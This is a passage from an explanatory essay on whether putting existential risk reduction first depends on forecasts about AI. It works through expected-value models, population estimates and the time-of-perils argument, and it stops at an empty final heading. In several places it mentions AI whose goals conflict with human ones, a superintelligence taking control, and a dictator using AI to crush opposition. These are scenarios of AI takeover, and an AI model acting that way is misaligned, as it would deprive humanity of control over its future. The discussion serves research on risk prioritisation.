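# Does the priority of reducing existential risk depend on forecasts about AI?

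## What it means to put existential risk first, and where AI forecasts enter

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Since the early 2000s, several philosophers have argued that reducing these risks should take priority over other good causes, such as fighting poverty or disease. Many donors and researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that do the most good, now agree.

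Much of their case now concerns artificial intelligence. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, describes a view that seems fairly common among people who worry about AI. On this view, humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, mostly because powerful AI systems may pursue goals that conflict with human ones. If developers build "aligned" AI, whose goals do not conflict with ours, it will deal with the other dangers too, and a very long and very good future will follow. If they fail, that future is lost. If this view is right, hardly any other cause matters as much. But it could be wrong in several ways, and the question is how much priority reducing existential risk would still deserve if it were.

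### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The usual definition of existential catastrophe, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Greaves (2023) explains the wording in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. "Premature" is there because physics rules out surviving for ever. "Intelligent life" replaces "humans" because, from an impartial point of view, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if equally intelligent and sentient successors took over, and those successors could be artificial.

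Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone would also leave out too much. Greaves lists catastrophes that some people would survive, including a nuclear war that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence level, a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people from then on. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds a case in which a superintelligent AI takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves human beings much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

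People who quote probabilities often blur the distinction between existential catastrophe and extinction. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill 2025) gives an estimate of each. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 16 per cent for this century is for existential catastrophe, while the figure of about 4 per cent from the forecasting site Metaculus is for extinction.

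How bad a future must be before the loss counts as "drastic" is partly a matter of choice. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets 100 per cent at a future so good that one gives only a 0.01 per cent chance to anything better, and counts an event as a catastrophe only if it more or less guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A future with one per cent of that value would then count as survival, which many people would find odd. Moving the cut-off leaves the value of every outcome the same, but changes whether work to prevent an outcome counts as "reducing existential risk" or as "trajectory change" (a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs).

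### Importance and priority

Even an enormous problem can be a poor place to spend additional money. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is a standard tool for judging this. Its main factors are scale (how much good it would do to solve the whole problem), solvability (what fraction of the problem would be solved if the resources devoted to it doubled) and neglectedness (how few resources it already receives).

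Some invented numbers show how these combine. Problem A is worth 1,000 units of good if solved and already receives $1 billion a year. Problem B is worth 100 units and receives $10 million. Suppose that doubling the money would solve 5 per cent of either problem. The extra $1 billion for A would do 50 units of good, and the extra $10 million for B would do 5. An extra dollar would therefore do ten times as much good on B, even though solving B is worth only a tenth as much.

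In budgeting, a priority is a claim about where the next unit of money or work should go. The answer can change as a cause receives more funding, because funders tend to take the cheapest opportunities first. A cause that deserves the first million may not deserve the hundredth, so setting priorities should produce a division of effort rather than a single winner. Bostrom's Maxipok principle is much stronger. Under it, anyone acting for the impartial good should try to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which in effect makes risk reduction the only aim.

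### The basic formula

Both versions usually rest on expected value. To find the expected value of an act, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Applied to work on existential risk, this gives:

*value of risk work = reduction in the probability of catastrophe per unit of effort × value lost if catastrophe occurs*

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a $10 million programme lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, the programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 per life. Counting future generations as well would raise the expected number of lives saved and lower the cost per life.

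The current level of risk does not appear in the formula. If the value at stake is the same, reducing risk from 20 per cent to 19 is worth as much as reducing it from 2 per cent to 1. The level matters indirectly, because nobody can remove more risk than there is, and a large risk may be easier or harder to reduce than a small one. A high risk that persists also lowers the expected value of the future. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Its simplest model assumes the same risk in every century. At 20 per cent per century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as a century of human life, compared with nearly a thousand times as much at 0.1 per cent.

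A slightly fuller version leaves room for trajectory change. Write *P* for the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* for the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with catastrophe itself set at zero. If an action moves these from *P* and *K* to *P′* and *K′*, its total effect is

*(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)*

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the left-hand term existential impact and the right-hand term trajectory impact. Existential impact is the same as the basic formula. Maxipok is safe only if, for the actions that matter most, trajectory impact is always small compared with existential impact.

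### Whose loss counts

The "value lost" depends on moral views as well as facts. On the **total view**, outcomes are better when they contain more total wellbeing, so extra happy lives add value and extinction loses the value of all the lives it prevents. On a **person-affecting view**, acts matter because of how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, so creating a happy person is not in itself a gain.

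If everyone alive became painlessly infertile and then lived out a normal life, this could be among the worst things that ever happened on the total view. On a person-affecting view it would be far less bad, because the harms would be limited to some grief and a hard old age with nobody younger to do the work. A sudden extinction that killed 8 billion people would be terrible on either view. Greaves is cautious about what person-affecting views imply for extinction, and adds that views giving very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to imply that extinction is bad at all.

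**Longtermism** is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one. Thornley's *Summary*, a digest of the best-known defence of strong longtermism, by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, distinguishes two forms. One concerns which acts have the most value and the other concerns what people ought to do, and someone could accept the first without the second. The total view is only one of the routes to strong longtermism. Neither form implies that preventing extinction comes first, since a longtermist might think that trajectory change does more good.

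### What an AI forecast changes

Forecasts about AI affect several parts of the formula. They change estimates of how large the near-term risk is and how far effort can lower it. They also change estimates of how long the future will last if humanity survives, how safe it will be, and how good it will be.

Bernard breaks down the popular picture along the same lines. Existential risk must be high now and possible to reduce, aligned AI must make it very low and keep it there, and the resulting future must be long, large and good. A moral claim then makes that future overwhelmingly worth pursuing. Bernard divides this argument into 18 premises and points out that someone who gave each a 75 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument a 0.56 per cent chance. That number deserves little weight, as Bernard also says. The premises are surely correlated (an AI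 able to stop engineered pandemics could probably also stop a rogue AI), and some may not be needed. Separating them is still useful, because someone could be right that existential risk is high now but wrong that aligned AI would make it very low and keep it low.

Four simplified forecasts cover most of the disagreement.

| Forecast | Near-term risk | What effort can change | Safety after survival | Value after survival |
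|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-outcome | High, mostly from AI | Which of the two outcomes happens | Very high and lasting | Very high |
| Continuing-risk | Can be just as high | The odds for this century, perhaps for a few more | Poor, century after century | Good while it lasts |
| Gradual-change | Low from AI; other risks remain | Mostly non-AI risks and ordinary social harms | No sudden improvement | Continues from the present, with no near-term utopia |
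| Mixed-survival | Humans may die out, but some civilisation goes on | Who or what survives, and how well things go | High | Anywhere from terrible to excellent |

According to the popular **two-outcome forecast**, AI will soon cause either extinction or a very long, prosperous and safe future. On this forecast, every input favours work on reducing risk, except perhaps how far effort can lower the danger.

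A forecast of near-certain doom is an extreme version of this one. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a rush to superintelligence to kill everyone, but they also think superintelligence could be wonderful if people took the time to do the job properly. The two possible outcomes are the same as before, but almost all the probability is on one of them, at least on the present course. This doesn't settle how valuable risk work is, because the work would be worth nothing if nothing could shift the odds, and an enormous amount if a halt to development could shift them a great deal.

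A high probability of doom weakens the rival case for trajectory change, which means improving the quality of the future if we survive. MacAskill concedes that the argument for this work fails for people who think doom very likely. The expected value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future given survival. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent, doubling the value given survival does 80 times as much good as adding one percentage point to the chance. If the chance is 1 per cent, the two do equal good.

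On the **continuing-risk forecast**, humanity may survive the arrival of advanced AI, but serious extinction risk persists century after century. Bernard mentions several ways this could happen. For instance, AI could speed up dangerous work in bioengineering, or some risks could be too hard for even an aligned AI to remove. This forecast can leave the near-term danger and the means of reducing it unchanged, but it affects how long humanity can expect to last after surviving that danger. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* models 20 combinations of risk and growth in value, including "great filters", a series of dangerous periods with calmer stretches between them. The same small cut in risk has vast value in only some of these combinations.

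On the **gradual-change forecast**, AI spreads like earlier technologies, with little near-term chance of either extinction or utopia. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. They argue that organisations adopt and adapt to new technology slowly, however fast AI methods improve. If they are right, the near-term risk of catastrophe from AI is small, and inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power matter more. AI would also not soon protect the world from other threats, so the risks from pandemics and nuclear war would stay roughly the same.

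Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting their view into an expected-value formula. They say that probabilities of AI catastrophe are based on neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so policymakers should look for measures that still help if the main assumptions prove false. This is a fair criticism of the formula's inputs, and it applies to confident optimists as much as to confident pessimists. But a donor with a fixed budget still has to divide it, and any division favours some guesses over others.

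The **mixed-survival forecast** is that some civilisation, human or AI, lasts very long, but its value could be anywhere from terrible to excellent. Forethought gives the example of a dictator who controls a stable world regime and might want the best for everyone, the worst, or anything in between. Bernard describes a future in which AI is aligned but animals continue to suffer on such a scale that this future is worse than nothing. The forecast affects the formula in two places. First, the average value of survival may be modest, or even negative. Second, if AI successors would carry on after humans and live well, human extinction would lose only the difference in value between their future and ours, which could be small.

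These are simplified cases, and most people will put some probability on each.

### A test for dependence on the forecast

We can test whether a moral view's priorities depend on AI by holding the view fixed, changing the forecast, and checking whether the recommended division of effort changes. If the division is the same under all four forecasts, the view is **forecast-independent**. Anyone who maximises expected value then doesn't need to settle how likely each forecast is, because a division that is best under every forecast is best whatever their probabilities. If the divisions differ, the probabilities matter, and the forecast with the most at stake can have the most influence even if it is unlikely.

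The priority of reducing existential risk depends on the ratio of its value to that of the next best cause. A new forecast might cut the value of risk work by nine-tenths and still leave it first, if it had been a hundred times as valuable as the next best cause. A forecast might also change the value of other causes. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within 20 years has less reason to fund a vaccine that needs 25 years of research, but as much reason as before to buy bed nets.

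We also cannot tell from a moral view's wording whether it will pass. "Give half to the world's poorest people and half to preventing extinction, whatever happens" passes trivially because it fixes the shares. "Do the most good for the poorest people alive today" does not mention AI or the far future, but it may still fail because extinction would kill the poorest along with everyone else.

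## The case for putting existential risk first because the future could be vast

The longtermist case dates from the Cold War. Its best-known starting point is in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He himself, as quoted in Coghlan's *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

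Counting deaths alone gives the opposite result. In a world of 8 billion people, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills only 80 million more. But the 80 million survivors of the smaller war could have children and rebuild. If their descendants lasted another million years, with 10 billion lives in each century, 100 trillion people would follow them. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, and anyone who counts that as a loss has a reason to agree with Parfit.

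The comparison assumes that the survivors would recover. If they never rose above subsistence, the smaller war would also be an existential catastrophe, and the gap between the two wars would shrink.

### Delay compared with failure

Parfit's argument requires only a long future on Earth. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how much more could be at stake if our descendants settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Bostrom assumed that computers around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. One star could then support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the region means losing 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also calculated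 that with only biological humans, 10 billion around each star, each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives.

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean this loss from delay, although many later writers use it to mean the loss from extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out. He concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk first, even though the loss from delay seems to imply that they should speed up technology above all else. His reason was that an existential catastrophe could prevent humanity from ever settling space. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

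That figure follows from a simplified calculation. Suppose a civilisation spread across the supercluster would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point is worth one per cent of that total, or 10 million years' worth of value. A year's delay loses one year's worth. By the same reasoning, a technology that brought settlement forward by ten years would not be worth an extra one in 100 million chance of catastrophe.

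The number of lives per second cancels out of this comparison, so someone who finds 10²⁹ absurd can still accept the conclusion. But the result does depend on how long the future lasts. If the civilisation would last only 10,000 years, perhaps because serious risk continued century after century, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of just 100 years.

In 2003, Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he offered utilitarians and non-utilitarians a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. The 2003 argument compares safety only with speed, so it cannot by itself justify ignoring how good such an outcome is. Forethought rejects Maxipok because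 some ways of improving a surviving civilisation might do as much good as preventing its loss.

### What $100 could do

Preventing a vast loss is a priority only if someone can do so at a reasonable cost. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that, in society's most important decisions, the best available options owe most of their value to effects more than about a century away. To support this claim, they estimate the cost-effectiveness of several options. Their rough upper limit for near-term good is insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, excluding any long-run effects.

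They then estimated how many people the future might hold. If humanity lasted a million years on Earth, with 10 billion lives per century, there would be 10¹⁴ lives to come. Thornley reaches the same number from a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. Settling the Solar System would raise the total to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if digital minds are possible. These scenarios differ so much in size that the largest dominate any average. A one in 10,000 chance of settling the Milky Way contributes 10³² expected lives by itself.

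Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴, and they say any reasonable estimate is at least that high. They repeated their calculations with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴ because some readers object to letting tiny probabilities decide the matter.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved, or equivalent, if 10²⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
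|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The pandemic estimate is based on a 1 in 22,000 chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next 100 years, and on the assumption that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that chance by a hundredth. The asteroid estimate is based mainly on a 1 in 150 million chance of a collision with an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1 per cent chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and supposed that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent one per cent of such catastrophes.

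If the future holds only 10¹⁴ lives, AI is the only one of the three risks where the money does more good than it would if spent on bed nets, and it does 4,000 times as much. But the estimate for AI has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their 0.1 per cent figure is deliberately low, since a survey of 352 AI researchers had found a median estimate of 5 per cent, but the claim about what $1 billion could achieve is their own judgement.

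If we expect 10¹⁸ future lives, the case for putting existential risk first doesn't depend on forecasts about AI, because pandemic preparedness does 8,000 times as much good as bed nets. A one in a billion chance of settling the Solar System is enough to give that many expected lives. Accepting either the AI figures or a very large future is therefore enough to reach the conclusion. If a reader rejects both, pandemic preparedness and bed nets do almost the same amount of good. Even then, pandemic preparedness might do more, because the $250 billion assumed for it is at the top of the range of expected costs and would pay for general health systems, with no special focus on preventing extinction.

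Greaves and MacAskill give an example of figures low enough for the argument to fail: 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001 per cent chance of AI catastrophe, and $1 billion of spending that would remove 0.001 per cent of that chance. AI work would then save 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious, and someone who holds the gradual-change forecast might well find it reasonable.

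AI affects more than one row of the table. Digital minds would raise the number of future lives, because each star could support more of them than humans and they would travel between stars more easily. A superintelligent AI could also make a bad outcome permanent. It might take control for its own ends, or a dictator might use it to crush all opposition and then hand power to it. The population could still be large in either case, since a ruling AI might create vast numbers of other AIs to work for it. Greaves and MacAskill see the loss in how badly those beings' lives could go.

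The estimates also assume that few others are already paying for the work. Greaves and MacAskill wrote when only one major foundation made AI risk a key focus, spending under $30 million a year on it. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10 per cent of its income on the best long-term projects. But they also pointed out that a donor who finds no good project today could pay for research into better ones, or invest the money until one appears. Critics who think nothing can be done must therefore also show that nobody is likely to find a good project later.

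### Why this period might be special

None of these calculations requires the danger to be greater now than at other times. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that the danger is greater now, and that people alive today therefore have an unusual chance to affect everything that follows.

Humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards for about 200,000 years, which suggests they pose little danger in any one century. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate, based on this record, that humanity could expect at least another 87,000 years if natural causes were the only threat. That puts natural extinction risk at no more than about 0.1 per cent per century. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the risks humans pose to themselves exceeded this natural risk only with the atomic bomb.

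Ord's explanation is that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom. *The Precipice* opens during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, when American warships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine and its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. His consent would have been enough on the three other Soviet submarines in the area, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. The episode is good evidence that luck has helped to prevent nuclear war. It is weaker evidence about extinction, and Ord wrote in 2024 that there is no known scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would cause human extinction.

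Ord thinks that over the next few centuries humanity will either learn to protect itself or, very likely, lose its potential permanently. He calls this period the "time of perils", a name he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It would end safely if humanity reached "existential security", a state in which risk is low and stays low. David Thorstad argues that if humanity never reaches that state, the expected future could be much shorter than the largest estimates suggest. However, Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, finds a reply by Richard Chappell persuasive.

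*The Precipice* gives Ord's best guesses, as of 2020, for the chance of existential catastrophe in the following 100 years:

- 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with human ones
- 1 in 30 from pandemics
- 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war
- 1 in 1,000 from climate change
- 1 in 6 from all causes together

Ord's total matches the odds in Russian roulette, a comparison that the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* traces to the cosmologist Martin Rees. AI accounts for about three-fifths of that total. Without AI, the remaining risk would be roughly 1 in 15, about half of it from pandemics. That is still dozens of times the natural rate, so much of Ord's case for a dangerous century would hold even if AI turned out to be harmless.

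In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers and said that none of the four risks had changed much. Nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen, while some developments had raised pandemic and AI risk and others had lowered them. Ord worried about the race between technology companies but welcomed the new interest from governments. Ord was also reassured that language models had absorbed a great deal about human values from their training text and were not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals. Ord expected people to succeed in building agents from them, however, and developers have since done so. It is therefore less reassuring now that the models are not inherently agents.

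### Which steps are moral

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney begin the standard argument with the empirical claims that risks from technology are worryingly high and that society could reduce them significantly. The argument also assumes that the future will be long and populous if humanity survives, which is another empirical claim. A new AI forecast could change any of these three claims.

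The argument's moral steps are that good lives count equally whenever people live them, that their value adds up across people, and that it is a loss if they never happen. The argument also assumes that it is rational to choose between options by expected value, even when the probabilities are tiny. Finally, it assumes that future lives will on the whole be worth living, which is partly a moral claim and partly an empirical one. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, because most people think that present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to settle space could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. But a civilisation that could provide such conditions might not do so.

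The case depends heavily on giving equal weight to lives at different times. If we discounted the value of future lives by 1 per cent a year, a life in 1,000 years' time would count for about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. Bostrom thinks the case could accommodate some discounting, and the value of a future with 10³⁸ lives per century would still be enormous. But discounting would change the comparison between safety and speed. Nearly all the discounted value would lie in the first few centuries after settlement, and reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about one year instead of 10 million.

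### Reasons that do not depend on the total view

The total view makes the argument easy, but many people who reject that view still think extinction would be uniquely bad. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the deaths alone cannot explain this, since billions of people will die anyway, many of them horribly and too young. The key difference seems to be that, without extinction, others will survive them.

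Parfit had a reason that did not depend on the number of lives. According to Coghlan, he was thinking mainly of progress in moral philosophy, which he believed religious assumptions had held back and which might be greatest in the millennia to come. Coghlan extends this to science, art and other human achievements. A few thousand more years on one planet might be enough for much of that progress, so this argument does not need 10²⁴ lives. But it offers no way to weigh future discoveries against the deaths of children from malaria, so it supports the claim that extinction would be terrible better than it guides decisions about where to donate.

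Others start from the bare intuition that extinction is the worst thing that could happen. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) discusses a version from the philosopher Jeff McMahan and finds the troubling implication that extinction might count as worse than survival even when survival would make things much worse for many people.

Bostrom's argument allows for richer ideas of a good life, including relationships, character and the appreciation of beauty, as long as a significant part of the good adds up across people. Greaves and MacAskill claim that their case also holds if we give extra weight to the worst off, and that being averse to risk strengthens it, because their proposals guard against catastrophe. Karri Heikkinen replies that the case is less robust than they suggest, because some plausible moral views restrict adding up benefits across people. On such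 a view, tiny gains in the prospects of trillions of people might never outweigh one person's strong claim to be saved from a fatal disease.

Person-affecting views are harder for the argument to accommodate, since many of them do not count the absence of future people as a loss. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the example of superintelligent AI. If a large population will exist whether or not an AI takes control, work on AI makes that population's lives better, which many person-affecting views can count as a gain. The same response works for someone who expects the future to be bad overall, because a long-lasting civilisation will exist either way and AI work could make it less bad. This response supports strong longtermism but gives no reason to prevent extinction as such. It also relies heavily on AI. Someone with a person-affecting view who came to expect gradual change would lose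 the main example and have to fall back on possibilities that Greaves and MacAskill mention only in passing, such as influencing the values the world converges on or preventing a totalitarian world government.

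## Why that case needs risk to fall after advanced AI arrives

The large figures in the longtermist case come from multiplying a small cut in this century's risk by an enormous number of future lives. But most of those people will live only if humanity also survives thousands of later centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out how much this matters. He accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, and still finds that people who think existential risk is high have trouble showing that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Their best hope is to claim that risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

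### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad starts with a model from Ord, which he calls the Simple Model. It treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, and it assumes that every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity's chance of getting through one century is then 1 − *r*, its chance of getting through two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. To find the expected value of the future, multiply the value of each century by the chance that humanity completes it, and add up the results:

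*V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r*

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it secures this century's value plus the expected value of everything afterwards, which together come to *v/r*. The risk level cancels out:

*gain = fr × v/r = fv*

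Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. At 20 per cent, the cut adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries, counting this one. At 2 per cent, it adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century, because the next century would be just as dangerous as before.

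Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so percentage points might be a fairer measure. But using them weakens the pessimist's case further. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.01*v/r*, which is half a century's value if the risk is 2 per cent but only a twentieth if it is 20 per cent. The same cut is worth less when the risk is high because the remaining risk continues and shortens the future.

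A century of human life is still worth a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable without being astronomically valuable. If we keep Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe and their guess about what $1 billion could prevent, but put total risk at 20 per cent in every century, with 10 billion lives in each, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.05 lives. That is twice as many as bed nets would save, compared with 4,000 times as many on their most cautious estimate of the future population. If AI accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points, rather than 0.1, $100 would save 5 lives, or 200 times as many as bed nets.

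So AI safety could still come first without a vast future, but that result would depend heavily on the guess about what $1 billion can achieve. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, that guess could be wrong by a factor of a billion without changing the result.

### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may well be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives, so Thorstad lets the value of each century grow over time. The tenth century is worth 10 times as much as the first if growth is linear, 100 times as much if it is quadratic, and 1,000 times as much if it is cubic. Cubic growth might fit a civilisation spreading through space at a steady speed in all directions. He also considers an action that lowers risk by the same fraction in every future century.

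| Assumption | Value of cutting risk by a fraction *f* | 10% cut when risk is 20% | 10% cut when risk is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | *fv* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear growth | *fv/r* | 0.5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic growth | *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² | 4.5*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic growth | *fv*(*r*² − 6*r* + 6)/*r*³ | 60.5*v* | 75 million *v* |
| Constant value, risk cut in every century | *fv*/((1 − *f*)*r*) | 0.56*v* | 56*v* |

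Growth raises the value of risk reduction at any level of risk, but much more when risk is low. At 20 per cent per century, humanity is unlikely to last until the most valuable centuries arrive. Even cutting that risk by 90 per cent in every century, for ever, would be worth only 45 centuries. Thorstad doubts that anything we do now could change risk so far ahead, since institutions founded today would have to last, or produce successors, for millions of years.

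These growth patterns leave out a sudden jump in value. One participant in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Thorstad's argument, suggests that value could grow very fast until it reaches a physical limit, perhaps more than a billion times its present level. Thorstad replies that he hadn't explicitly considered this pattern.

Suppose humanity settles the Solar System after ten centuries, and each later century contains 10¹⁹ lives instead of 10¹⁰. Even if existential risk stayed at 20 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth as much as about 10 million centuries like the present one.

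Strictly speaking, then, the longtermist case can survive without a fall in risk if value rises fast enough. But people spread across the Solar System would then still face a one in five chance of extinction every century, which is odd because few threats other than a hostile AI seem able to cause that much risk. Anyone who expects such rapid expansion will probably also expect risk to fall.

### If the danger is short

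To model Ord's time of perils, Thorstad supposes that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls to *q* and stays there. The safe future is worth *S* = *v*(1 − *q*)/*q* to those who reach it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

*fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S*

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, which cannot exceed one century's value. Nearly all the potential gain comes from the part after it, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor. This is the extra chance of surviving this century, *fr*, times the chance of surviving the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. The table gives results for a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk, in units of *v*.

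| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

For example, with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, the cut adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the next one and reaching a future worth 999 centuries. Multiplying these three numbers gives 16. (A sentence in Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160 for this case, but his formula and table both give 16.) If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the result is about the same as in the Simple Model at all three levels of later risk, because humanity has about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving that long.

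Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Either can expect a long and happy life if they survive that period. The first person has a 64 per cent chance of surviving, so spending heavily on protection makes sense. The second has almost no chance, and would do better to make the remaining days as happy as possible.

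Risk has to fall very far as well as soon. A later risk of 0.01 per cent per century is roughly Ord's estimate for natural hazards alone, so humanity would have to eliminate nearly all the risk that people create. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population estimate, 10¹⁴ future lives, requires about the same level of risk. At 10 billion lives per century, that many lives would take 10,000 centuries, which is how long humanity could expect to last at a risk of 0.01 per cent per century.

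The two-outcome forecast about AI is an extreme case of the same model, in which the danger ends this century. If later risk were one in a million per century, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth about 20,000 centuries. Pessimism about present risk strengthens the argument in this case, because doubling the risk doubles the value of cutting it by a tenth. With *N* dangerous centuries, the crucial factor is largest when the risk per century, *r*, equals 1/*N*. A higher risk therefore strengthens the case up to 50 per cent if there are two dangerous centuries, but only up to 10 per cent if there are ten. Thorstad's point that pessimism undermines the case thus applies much more to long periods of danger than to short ones.

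### How much the assumptions matter

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's companion to Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities, extends these models. It uses years instead of centuries and lets the effects of an action last for different lengths of time. The table shows the value of cutting extinction risk by 0.01% in relative terms for five years. The unit is the value of a year like 2023, when about 8 billion people were alive.

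| How risk changes | Constant value | Cubic growth | Fast growth up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 4.4 hours | 4 months | 180 years |
| Falls after one dangerous period | 3.2 days | 54,600 years | 8,620 years |
| Falls, but one more dangerous period follows | 2.7 days | 44,100 years | 6,990 years |
| Declines exponentially | 4.6 hours | 7 months | 203 years |

The largest number is about 100 million times the smallest. A drop in risk makes the action about 18 times as valuable if value is constant, but more than 100,000 times as valuable if value grows cubically. A second dangerous period, such as an encounter with hostile aliens, reduces the value by only about a fifth. The longtermist case therefore still holds if danger returns once, provided there are long safe periods in between.

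The smallest number is 4.4 hours for each person alive. Muñoz Morán counts each year of life as 0.85 healthy years, so this adds up to about 3.4 million healthy years. Whether the cut is a good use of money depends on its cost, which his model doesn't estimate.

How long the reduction in risk lasts also matters. If value is constant and risk falls after one dangerous period, a reduction that lasts 50 years is worth 50 times as much as one that lasts a year, but one that lasts 500 years is worth only slightly more than twice as much as one that lasts 50. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions would keep reducing risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change, and because somebody else might have done the same thing later anyway.

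### Three alleged mistakes

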